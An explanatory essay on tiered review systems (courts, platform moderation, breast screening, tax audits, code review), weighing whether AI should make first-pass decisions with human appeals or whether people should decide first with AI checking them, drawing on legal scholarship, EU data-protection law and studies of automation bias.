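# Which Tier of a Review Hierarchy to Hand to AI First

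## What a review hierarchy is and where AI can enter it

A review hierarchy is a system for deciding cases in tiers. One person, office or machine decides every case first (the first pass), and someone else can re-examine that decision and change it (review). Courts are the familiar example. In the US federal system, a district judge tries the case, the losing side can appeal to a panel of three circuit judges, and whoever loses there can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, though the justices mostly choose which cases they take (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, *How AI can learn from the law*, 2023). Social media companies, cancer screening programmes, tax agencies and software teams also decide in tiers, and each of these fields now uses AI in at least one tier.

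An institution that wants fewer mistakes could spend more on the first decision or add a second tier. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1995) argued that it might prefer a second tier because losing parties often know something about whether the decision against them was wrong. A right to appeal uses that knowledge at low cost, since the higher tribunal hears only the cases that someone brings. The argument also gives a reason for the loser, rather than the higher tribunal, to start the appeal. But it depends on there being a loser who knows about the mistake.

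Appeals can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, pointed out that adjudicators who expect an appeal will try to avoid it by deciding well. An AI model has no career to protect, so the prospect of reversal improves its first-pass decisions only if its operators study the reversals and correct the model.

### What sets a review in motion

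Review hierarchies differ most in what triggers a review. An appeal happens only if an affected person asks for one. This keeps costs down, but a case goes unreviewed if nobody knows or cares enough to object.

In second reading, a second judge looks at every case, whether or not anyone has complained. This takes roughly twice the labour and produces disagreements that someone has to settle. The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer distinguishes between settling them by arbitration, in which a third reader looks at the case, and by consensus, in which the original two readers discuss it until they agree. It also matters whether the second reader works blind, since one who can see the first reader's decision may rely on it.

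A random audit fully examines cases drawn by chance. It corrects few mistakes directly because it covers few cases, but it is useful because it measures the error rate across all cases, including errors that would never have led to a complaint. The IRS, the US federal tax agency, audits a random sample of returns to learn what a normal return looks like, then compares other returns against that.

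Many institutions also use triage, which means sorting cases by estimated risk or difficulty to decide who, if anyone, examines them. Triage can reveal mistakes that nobody has complained about, but reviewers won't see a type of mistake that the risk score doesn't account for.

Whatever triggers a review, reviewers also need to know how much to defer to the earlier decision. Cohen and colleagues take two standards from the courts. Under "de novo" review, the higher court decides the issue afresh, while under "clear error" review, it defers to the trial court unless the mistake is plain. Two institutions with identical appeal routes can therefore correct very different numbers of mistakes if they use different standards.

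### Four hierarchies

On a social media platform, the first pass is the decision to remove a post, suspend an account or take no action. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires the platform to give the user reasons for a restriction, including any use it made of automated tools. The Act then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. A user who is still dissatisfied can turn to an independent dispute body, whose rulings do not bind the platform, and can go to court at any stage. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these dispute bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

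Breast screening has no appeal stage. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two trained readers each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The next step varies from place to place. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied two London centres. At one, arbitrators review only the cases on which the readers disagree, while at the other they review every case that either reader wants to recall.

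US tax audits have the most tiers of the four. The IRS's *The Examination (Audit) Process* (2006), an older fact sheet, describes computer programs that score each return for the likelihood that an audit would change it. Staff screen the highest-scoring returns and select some for an examiner, who audits them and may propose a different tax bill. Most taxpayers accept the changes. A taxpayer who disagrees can see the examiner's manager, go to an appeals office inside the agency, petition the Tax Court, and then appeal to higher courts if they agree to hear the case. The IRS's *Fairness and Integrity in Enforcement Selection* (2016) describes the appeals office as independent and impartial, and says that managers review the selection of returns at each phase.

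In software the hierarchy is shorter and less formal. An author writes a change to a program and judges it ready, which is the first pass. A reviewer, usually a colleague, reads the change and either approves it or asks for corrections. Someone then merges the change, adding it to the code that everyone shares. In a team that requires review of every change, the review is a form of second reading, except that the author and reviewer can settle disagreements between themselves.

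### Where AI can stand

If AI makes the first pass and people hear appeals, AI sees every case and people see only the few that someone contests. The AI's decision stands in all the others, so in practice AI has the last word on most of what the institution does. EU law leaves room for this arrangement on platforms, but the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on appeals, which it calls complaints, and bars platforms from making those decisions solely by automated means.

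People can still review every case when AI reads first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), a commercial AI tool served as first reader for about half of the readings. Four radiologists, acting as second readers, each read the mammograms of all 220 women with the first reader's marks in view, and could accept the marks, dismiss them or add their own. The radiologists had the final say on every case, but this required a full human reading of every mammogram.

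AI can instead take the second reader's place, as it did in the study by Warren and colleagues. A human reader and the AI tool each read every case, and human arbitrators make the final decision on the smaller number that the centre's rules send to them. When both readers agree that a woman needs no recall, her case gets no further review. Almost 9% of the women, including those with breast implants, would still need two human readers because the tool's rules excluded them.

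A more cautious design adds AI after the human readers have finished. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen that ran an AI tool on 10,889 women's mammograms alongside ordinary double reading. The human readers did not see the AI's opinion while they worked. The researchers released it only where the AI favoured recall and the readers had decided against it. Human reviewers then looked at those cases again and made the final decision.

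Triage divides the final decisions between AI and people. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening and found several versions. In some, AI clears the lowest-risk mammograms and no person reads them; the share cleared this way ranged from 20% to 70%. Others also let AI recall the highest-risk women without a human reading, so people read only the mammograms in the middle of the range. A large Swedish trial called MASAI was more conservative. Radiologists read every mammogram, and the AI score determined whether one or two of them read it.

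The tax score is also triage. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that in most of the IRS's AI projects on compliance and fraud, the AI supplies a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to pursue the audit or investigation. Officials do decide the cases that reach them, but a return with a low score may never reach an official unless something else flags it, such as an employer's wage report that does not match the return.

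AI could also arbitrate, seeing only the disputed cases and making the final decision on them. Screening researchers have mostly kept that job for people. Sossavi and colleagues found that when AI replaced one of the two readers and the design included arbitration, a breast-screening specialist settled disagreements between the AI and the remaining reader. Some designs dropped the arbitration tier and recalled any woman whose images either the AI or the single radiologist flagged as abnormal, so neither reader could stop a recall the other had ordered.

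In code review, AI can write the changes or review them. If AI writes them, human reviewers have to handle however many it produces. If people write them and AI reviews, AI reads every change, and whoever has permission to merge makes the final decision. That person may read the AI's comments closely or merge as soon as the AI approves.

### Two kinds of error

All of these institutions can err by acting when they should not have (a false positive) or by failing to act when they should have (a false negative). For a review hierarchy, the important difference between these errors is who finds out about them.

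| Field | Acting wrongly | Failing to act | Who can object to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Removing a post that breaks no rule. The author gets a notice and can complain. | Leaving up a post that incites violence | Someone who saw the post and reported it, if anyone did |
| Breast screening | Recalling a healthy woman. Further tests clear her. | Giving the all-clear to a woman with cancer | Nobody, until she has symptoms or attends her next screening |
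| Tax | Charging tax that the taxpayer does not owe. The taxpayer can appeal. | Passing over a return that hides income | Nobody who knows of it, since the taxpayer gains by keeping quiet |
| Code | Blocking a sound change. The author can argue. | Merging a change with a hidden defect | Users who run into the defect after the merge |

A wrong decision that nobody appeals is an uncontested error. It may go unappealed because nobody knows of it, because it harms nobody in particular, or because the person it harms cannot afford to fight it. Failures to act go uncontested far more easily than wrongful actions do. In the Aberdeen study, the AI tool picked out 1,345 women whom the human readers had decided not to recall. Reviewers took a second look and recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer. Ordinary double reading had found 106 cancers among all the women screened. Without the extra look,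 each of the 11 would have received a normal result, and a right of appeal would not have helped her because she would have had no reason to use it.

The asymmetry depends partly on how lawmakers write the rules. The Digital Services Act gives the right to complain both to people whose posts a platform has removed and to people who have reported a post. In 39% of the eligible disputes that Appeals Centre Europe received, the user wanted the platform to take something down. Without this rule, nobody could appeal when a platform wrongly leaves a post up. Somebody still has to see the post and report it, and the rule would be hard to copy in tax because the person best placed to report hidden income is usually the one hiding it.

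### Measuring what review corrects

The appeal rate is the share of first-pass decisions that people appeal. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change. Institutions readily publish reversal rates, which readers easily mistake for error rates. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. This doesn't mean that platforms get 30% of all their decisions wrong, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, and the figure leaves out decisions that nobody appealed.

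Even the reversal rate depends on what the institution counts. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the disputes in which it could examine the content. In another 7,378 disputes, the platform sent nothing and the centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those rulings raises the rate to about 88%.

The correction share is the share of all first-pass mistakes that review corrects. It is the most important number for choosing a tier and the hardest to get. It depends on how many mistakes reach a reviewer and how many of those the reviewer corrects, so an institution can have a high reversal rate and still leave nearly all of its mistakes uncorrected. Estimating it requires an independent measure of the mistakes nobody contested, such as a random audit.

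Reviewer capacity is the number of cases that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. When more arrive, cases wait or reviewers skim them. The hierarchy still has a human tier, but that tier corrects less than its designers expected.

### The question and four answers

An institution that decides in tiers and is about to give one tier to AI must choose whether AI will make the initial decisions, with people hearing appeals, or review the decisions people make.

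Cohen and colleagues favour letting AI decide first and bringing people in only when someone appeals. The opposite view is that people should keep making the first decision and AI should check those decisions for mistakes. Others would have AI close the clear cases by itself and pass the rest to people. A fourth view is that people should stop ruling on individual cases and oversee the system that decides them.

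## The view that AI should decide first and people should hear appeals

Organisations that keep a human in the loop usually have someone check each AI output before acting on it. Cohen and colleagues, a group of law and business scholars, would involve people only when someone appeals, an arrangement they call "human-on-appeal". They write mostly about medicine, where a patient, relative, doctor or insurer could appeal, but think the design would also work in finance, commerce and criminal justice.

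Supporters of this view assume that the organisation already wants people involved somewhere, and ask only where to put them. Most of the benefits they list are therefore relative to having a person check every case, and they don't address whether some decisions need no human involvement at all.

### The case for human-on-appeal

Cost is the most obvious of their six reasons. Expert time is expensive and often scarce, and an expert who has to approve every AI output will be the bottleneck however fast the AI is. If 2% of people appeal, the same experts can cover fifty times as many decisions, or spend far more time on each case.

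Cohen and colleagues also think that people at the first stage often make decisions worse. In psychological studies since the 1950s, human judges have tended to be less reliable than statistical formulas. People do badly at unfamiliar tasks, and irrelevant details can bias them, so someone who must approve every output has many chances to make a correct one wrong. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to using the flaws in human judgment as an argument for machine decisions, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. Cohen and colleagues would leave moral considerations to the appeal stage, where, they argue, reviewers can weigh them more carefully and the organisation avoids trying to "automate morality".

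Appellants also provide new information. A staff member who validates AI outputs sees roughly the same information the AI had, whereas the person affected by the decision knows what is missing from the file and has a reason to point it out. If many appeals depend on the same missing fact, developers can add it to the model.

A right to appeal also gives people a voice, which may help them trust a decision they didn't want. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a fertility clinic that uses AI to rank embryos. A young patient with money may be content to let the AI decide, since she can have another round of treatment. An older patient with few eggs left may never have a child if the AI rejects her last embryo, so she is much more likely to want an embryologist to look again.

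Their remaining reason is that people can recognise when a rare fact should change the outcome. Suppose an algorithm helps to rank patients for donated kidneys and includes the distance between donor and recipient, because travel adds to the wait for an organ. That is sensible for most patients, who are near some donors and far from others. But a patient in Hawaii is thousands of miles from every donor on the mainland, so distance counts against them almost every time. A person hearing the patient's appeal can decide that this justifies an exception.

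Psychologists call such a fact a "broken-leg cue", after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict every week that a professor will go to the cinema, then fail in the week the professor breaks a leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone who hears about this one will predict that the professor will stay home.

Hawaii is an awkward example of this because more than a million people live there, and the designers could write a rule for all of them after the first successful appeal. The case better illustrates how appeals reveal missing variables. A kidney is a rival good, meaning that if one patient gets it, another doesn't. Cohen and colleagues think appeals are particularly useful for such goods because people are likely to worry about fairness. But if the patient in Hawaii wins, someone who has no part in the appeal moves down the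 list.

Timing is also a problem with kidneys. Lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton would let a machine decide first, subject to human override, when decisions are numerous and urgent and a person can quickly recognise and undo a mistake. Blocking a bank card after a suspicious purchase meets these conditions, since the bank can unblock it after a phone call. But once a kidney has been transplanted, it can't be given to the patient who should have had it, so that patient would have to appeal earlier, when they learn where they stand on the list.

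### Three design choices from the courts

Cohen and colleagues accept that these benefits depend on how an organisation designs its appeals, and they take three design choices from the US courts.

Proponents of this view think that how far a reviewer should defer to the AI depends on which of them is better at the question. If the question is purely one of accuracy, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs another look, the AI may well be better, and the reviewer should change its result only for clear error. If the complaint is that the model itself is unfair or measures the wrong thing, people should consider the matter afresh. Proponents cite an algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, which used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Black patients in the data had cost less to treat, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them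 than for equally sick white patients. Deferring to the algorithm would be a mistake here because it was doing what its designers had built it to do.

An organisation must also choose who hears the appeals. Most appeals from federal district courts go to regional courts of appeals, but patent appeals all go to one specialised court, whose judges tend to know more about science and patents. A hospital could likewise send every appeal about one AI tool to the same team. That team would build up expertise and something like precedent, and could turn its rulings into general norms for the developers. If many hospitals use the same tool, a single outside body could hear all their appeals, much as outside auditors examine company accounts. But this might not suit a tool that each hospital has adjusted to its own patients, and it raises questions about legal liability and the sharing of patient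 data. As a compromise, Cohen and colleagues suggest that each hospital run its own appeals using a common template.

Central review also lets reviewers consider many cases together. They might have found the problem with the cost-based algorithm by comparing a few hundred patients' files, though no single file would have revealed it. But this works only if enough of the affected patients appeal, and a patient has no obvious way of finding out that an equally sick stranger received slightly more help.

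The last choice is how easy it should be to appeal. If everyone appeals, people end up reviewing everything and the savings disappear. An organisation could discourage weak appeals by letting reviewers choose which cases to hear, as the Supreme Court mostly does, or by charging a flat fee, making the loser pay or penalising frivolous appeals. It could also encourage strong appeals by providing free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders, or by paying people who appeal and win. Cohen and colleagues say the right mix depends partly on whether people can judge the merits of their own case before deciding to appeal. People who were refused without being given reasons usually can't judge this.

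They also acknowledge that when they wrote in 2023, there was little direct evidence comparing human-in-the-loop designs. The exception they cite is a study by Martin and Waldman (2023) of what makes people see AI decisions as legitimate, which included the option of appealing to an internal review board. That study is relevant to trust, but it doesn't show how many wrong decisions appeals correct. The Digital Services Act has since produced figures on a very large number of appeals. These figures show how appeals turn out on platforms as they now operate, but there is no comparison group in which people checked every decision first.

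### Huq's objection

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people need a human decision-maker. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers four grounds for a general right to one and finds that none justifies it: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the charge that machines do not reason or treat people as individuals, and harm to society at large. Because people design and run the machines, Huq thinks the real dispute is about when a person gets involved, which is the same question as which tier to give to AI.

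Some of Huq's own material supports appeals. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, and she lost federal housing assistance as a result. The mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. But Huq also mentions Flint, Michigan, which had an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city returned to human judgment and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

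Huq addresses appeals directly in *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a Psyche essay for general readers, and makes two objections. The first is that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Huq traces this finding to Meehl, who also gave the broken-leg example. The finding and the example are compatible, since a reviewer may be right to override the formula for a broken leg and still do harm overall by overriding it in too many other cases.

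The second objection is that appeals can make a biased first pass worse. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams, the International Baccalaureate used coursework and past data to estimate the grades of 175,000 students, and the UK did something similar for A-levels. Suppose the estimates favoured wealthy schools, as critics of the A-level grades alleged. Wealthy families are better placed to appeal, so they would win most of the corrections, including some for students who had deserved their low grades. Grades that were too high would stay in place because nobody would appeal against them.

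Whether appeals add mistakes depends on what share of them are justified and how good the reviewers are. Let *w* be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, *c* the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and *f* the chance that a reviewer overturns a right one. Appeals reduce errors only if *wc* is greater than (1 − *w*)*f*. The table applies this to 1,000 appeals, using invented figures. Reviewers who decide afresh correct 70% of the wrong decisions and overturn 10% of the right ones, while deferential reviewers correct 50% and overturn 2%.

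| Wrong decisions among 1,000 appeals | Standard of review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Afresh | 210 | 70 | 140 fewer errors |
| 300 | Deferential | 150 | 14 | 136 fewer errors |
| 100 | Afresh | 70 | 90 | 20 more errors |
| 100 | Deferential | 50 | 18 | 32 fewer errors |

With these figures, fresh review does more harm than good once fewer than one appeal in eight is justified. Deferential review remains useful until the share falls below about one in 26. The institution might not notice the harm, because in the third row it would report 160 reversals, 90 of which would be new mistakes.

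Michigan's MiDAS system, which the state used between 2013 and 2015 to flag fraudulent unemployment claims, shows how badly an automated first pass can go. Huq reports that it flagged 40,195 claims by algorithm alone and that about 85% of those flags, or roughly 34,000, were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. The two groups of claims may have differed, but on its face the comparison favours keeping people in the first pass. Huq replies that 44% is not much better than a coin toss, and that the real question is whether any affordable system could detect fraud accurately.

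Having people hear only appeals would have worked poorly in Michigan. An appeals office would have had to hear tens of thousands of justified complaints, and anyone who didn't complain would have faced a large penalty for something they hadn't done. The agency also had little financial reason to look for the fault, since its revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million.

Huq would replace individual appeals with a right to a "well-calibrated" machine, enforced by compulsory audits or an ombudsman. An audit would examine how often the machine errs, whether the errors fall mainly on vulnerable groups, and whether its designers can justify their choices given the best technology available. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses this shift in emphasis and predicts that the public may eventually demand that AI make government decisions.

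### How far the replies go

Deferential review is the best reply to Huq's first objection. It limits the damage reviewers can do but leaves some mistakes uncorrected, a drawback that the table suggests is small when many appeals are justified. It doesn't help people harmed by a biased model, because a deferential reviewer will tend to uphold whatever the model normally does. Cohen and colleagues would therefore have people review complaints about the model itself without deferring to it.

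Appeal assistants only partly answer the second objection. They help people who know a decision has gone against them and suspect it is wrong. They can't help with the grade that is too high, and they cost money the design was supposed to save. Without them, Huq's worry seems justified. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" for an arrangement in which most people get automated treatment and a well-off few get human attention, and gives human review of content moderation as one example.

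Fees are harder to defend. They would reduce weak appeals and so raise *w*, but a flat fee deters poor people with good cases sooner than rich people with bad ones. Charging only those who lose is fairer, though people who can't tell how strong their case is may still not risk appealing.

An institution can also have both appeals and audits. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules for the whole system. This seems right to the extent that appeals and audits find different problems. An audit can find a bias that no individual could detect, but it would probably have missed Catherine Taylor's problem, which was a single wrong record.

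### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automated first decisions. Article 22 gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is the standard example. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

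Under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This is very close to human-on-appeal. But the GDPR doesn't specify how good the human review has to be, as Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out.

The GDPR also rules out some of the options that Cohen and colleagues borrow from the courts. Organisations must act on requests under Article 22 free of charge unless a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, so they can't charge everyone a flat fee to appeal. Reviewers also can't choose which appeals to hear, as Supreme Court justices can, because the person appealing has a right to human intervention.

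On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the AI recommends. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision.

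The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The Court was concerned that people might otherwise get no explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

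After SCHUFA, an institution can't assume that its first pass is human because a person signs the result. It depends on how heavily that person relies on the score, and the ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A plan in Nevada, which EU law does not cover, shows how little the person can end up contributing. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the state wanted AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agrees signs the draft, but one who disagrees has to revise it and the agency then investigates the discrepancy, so agreeing is much less trouble. If an appeals tier worked like this, AI would in effect decide the appeal as well as the original case.

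In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that this right has failed at all the purposes people have given for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. Adam-Prassl doubts that putting humans in the loop is enough to foster human agency, and wants the law to foster it by other means.

Article 22 may soon become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. At present, someone can challenge a lender that relies on the contract exception by arguing that automation isn't necessary because an employee could have made the same decision. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, would let the lender automate the decision even if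 a person could have made it, but would require the lender to choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, lists no changes to that passage. In a separate paper, EDRi (2026) objects that loosening the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

None of this is law yet. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl expects it to do so in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). For now, a European lender that wants AI to decide first must still fit one of the existing exceptions. If it relies on a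 contract or on consent, it must have a person ready to hear the appeal.

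## The view that people should decide first and AI should check them

An institution can avoid most of these legal difficulties by having a person make the first decision. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it is much less of an obstacle to a lender whose staff judge each application and then use an AI tool to check for mistakes. The staff's decision stands unless the tool flags a possible mistake, in which case someone reviews the application again.

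*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) recommends roughly this arrangement for public decisions such as those in criminal justice. A person would judge first, and AI would then give a second opinion, warning of possible human error. If the two differed, a third party such as an outside auditor or a committee would make the final decision.

### The case for a human first pass

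A second opinion adds little if it depends on the first. A person who sees the AI's answer before judging may simply adopt it, which leaves the institution with something closer to one opinion than two. If the person decides first, the AI's answer can't sway them. Operators can also keep the AI independent fairly easily by leaving the person's decision out of its input, whereas it is much harder to stop a busy official from reading a recommendation that is already on the screen.

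The biggest advantage of AI checking over appeals is that it can cover every decision, at little extra cost per case. It may therefore catch errors that no one contests, which never reach an appeals tier. The extra look in Aberdeen worked this way and found 11 cancers that two human readers had missed.

A mistaken AI flag also does no direct harm until a person acts on it. If Michigan's MiDAS software had only checked caseworkers' decisions, its false fraud flags would have wasted a lot of staff time, but nobody would have faced a penalty until a caseworker agreed with a flag. This protection depends on the caseworker's judgment, though, and many of Michigan's fraud findings were false even when people worked with the system.

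If the AI misses a person's mistake, the institution is no worse off than without the AI, unless staff have become careless because they expect the AI to catch their errors.

Supporters also worry that future reviewers won't develop the skill they need. People who hear appeals need to know what an ordinary case looks like, and they usually learn this by deciding a lot of them. If AI makes the first decisions, current reviewers can rely on their past experience for a while, but their successors will have seen only the few, unusual cases that people contest.

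### What it costs

A person still has to decide every case, so the institution gives up the main saving of human-on-appeal and must also pay someone to settle disagreements. This approach saves labour only if two people already judge each case and AI can replace one of them, as in breast screening.

People and the AI can disagree often even when both are good judges. Suppose that people get 4% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, the AI gets 6% wrong, and their mistakes are independent. If *h* is the human error rate and *a* is the AI's, they disagree in a share *h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*) of cases. For 10,000 cases, these invented rates give the following results.

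| Result | Cases | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,024 | The decision stands |
| Person wrong, AI right | 376 | Someone settles the disagreement |
| Person right, AI wrong | 576 | Someone settles the disagreement |
| Both wrong | 24 | The mistake stands |

The AI and the person disagree in almost one case in ten, which means 952 extra reviews, and the person was right in about 60% of those cases. Without the AI there would have been 400 mistakes. If whoever settles the disagreements is right 90% of the time, about 119 mistakes remain. If they are right only 60% of the time, about 405 remain, slightly more than without the AI. If they always side with the person, all 400 remain.

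The assumption that people and AI make mistakes independently is optimistic, because they often find the same cases hard. When they do, they share more than 24 mistakes and the check catches fewer.

Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. The Aberdeen reviewers took about 122 second looks for each extra cancer they found. That may be a good use of a radiologist's time, but few cities would do that much checking to find one wrongly cancelled parking fine.

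### What happens when people see the AI's answer first

Psychologists distinguish two ways a machine's answer can distort a person's judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the answer when one's own judgment would have been better. Someone with this bias may adopt a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever information comes first, so a person who sees the machine's answer first tends to stay too close to it.

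RisCanvi, which prison officials in Catalonia use to assess whether inmates will reoffend, shows why the order might matter. The tool gives its assessment first, and the official then confirms or changes it. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials change its assessment in only 3.2% of cases, although only 18% of the inmates it rates high risk reoffend.

The high rate of agreement suggests automation bias but doesn't prove it. Officials should agree with a tool whenever it is right, and the 18% applies only to inmates in the high-risk group. Officials may also agree because it is less work, since a different person must validate any change they make to the tool's assessment. Agreeing would also be less work for the referees in Nevada.

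Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the order matters. In the first, 150 people in Spain each judged three mock criminal cases. They read seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI system, and confirmed or changed it. Half gave their own judgment before seeing the assessment, and the other half gave theirs after confirming or changing it. The researchers had written the assessments and made the third one contradict the witness statements.

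In the second experiment, 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries reviewed nine cases, three of which included a wrong assessment. The researchers removed the more ambiguous statements, leaving five per case. Participants gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high).

| Measure | Own judgment first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, AI wrong: own judgment correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
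| Experiment 1, AI wrong: correct when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Experiment 1, AI right: own judgment correct in both cases | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Experiment 2, AI wrong: average guilt rating when the evidence pointed to innocence | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Experiment 2, AI wrong: average guilt rating when the evidence pointed to guilt | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Experiment 2, AI wrong: correct in all three cases when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 31.3% | 29.5% |

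When the AI was wrong, people clearly judged better if they had not yet seen its answer. In the first experiment, they also judged worse if they had not yet seen a right answer, so deciding first can protect people from the AI's mistakes but deprive them of its help. That disadvantage disappeared in the larger experiment, where the two groups' own judgments were about equally good when the AI was right.

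People who had judged the case well on their own became less accurate after seeing the AI's wrong assessment, which is a more awkward result for this view. Their final answers were not significantly better than those of people who had seen the assessment from the start. In the first experiment, 49 of the 74 people in the judgment-first group answered correctly on their own, but only 32 did after seeing the AI's assessment.

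Only 25 of the 150 participants in the first experiment gave in completely and endorsed the wrong assessment. Participants could also err by choosing "medium", which the researchers counted as inaccurate because the evidence clearly pointed one way.

Judging first therefore isn't enough if the same person can revise the decision after seeing the AI's answer. The institution has to record the original judgment and have someone else settle any disagreement, which is why Agudo and colleagues want a third party. The third party would also see the AI's answer, but alongside a competing human one. The experiments did not include a third party, so they don't show how well one would do.

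The participants were also members of the public judging short written cases that affected no real defendant. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that professionals behave much like laypeople in such tasks, and AI can mislead professionals too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI predictions. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7% of the time an inaccurate prediction led an expert to abandon a correct estimate.

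Researchers often measure this kind of influence as the "weight of advice":

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI prediction of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, while in one study family doctors assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. In their own experiment, which they analysed with a related statistical model, the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. The AI's influence grew when the experts were short of time, as reviewers with a backlog usually are.

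Moving halfway towards advice is sensible if the adviser is independent and about as good as you. But people also move towards bad advice, and often can't tell that it is bad.

### Whether the order matters when the AI is good

Agudo and colleagues made their imaginary AI wrong in a third of cases. There is less reason to protect people from the answers of a better system. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors, who worked through difficult diagnostic cases with a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4 language model. One group could consult the AI from the start. The other answered first, using ordinary medical references, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

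Doctors who answered first scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who had the AI from the start scored 85%. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group did significantly better, by about 9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts that most affect a patient. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group. This suggests that some doctors who answered first kept answers they should have dropped. The AI was GPT-4, which is now an old model, and the better the AI is, the more accuracy doctors will lose by sticking to their first answers.

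Still, the trial gives some support for using AI as a checker. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

In the study by Everett and colleagues, the doctors pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway. An institution could easily overlook this problem, and a checker that is biased towards the decision it is checking will miss mistakes. It is safer to run the AI on the case alone and compare the answers afterwards.

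The breast screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues tested a different worry, that people reviewing an AI's decisions will defer to it. The first reader was either a radiologist or the AI tool, and the researchers randomly chose whether to tell the second reader which it was.
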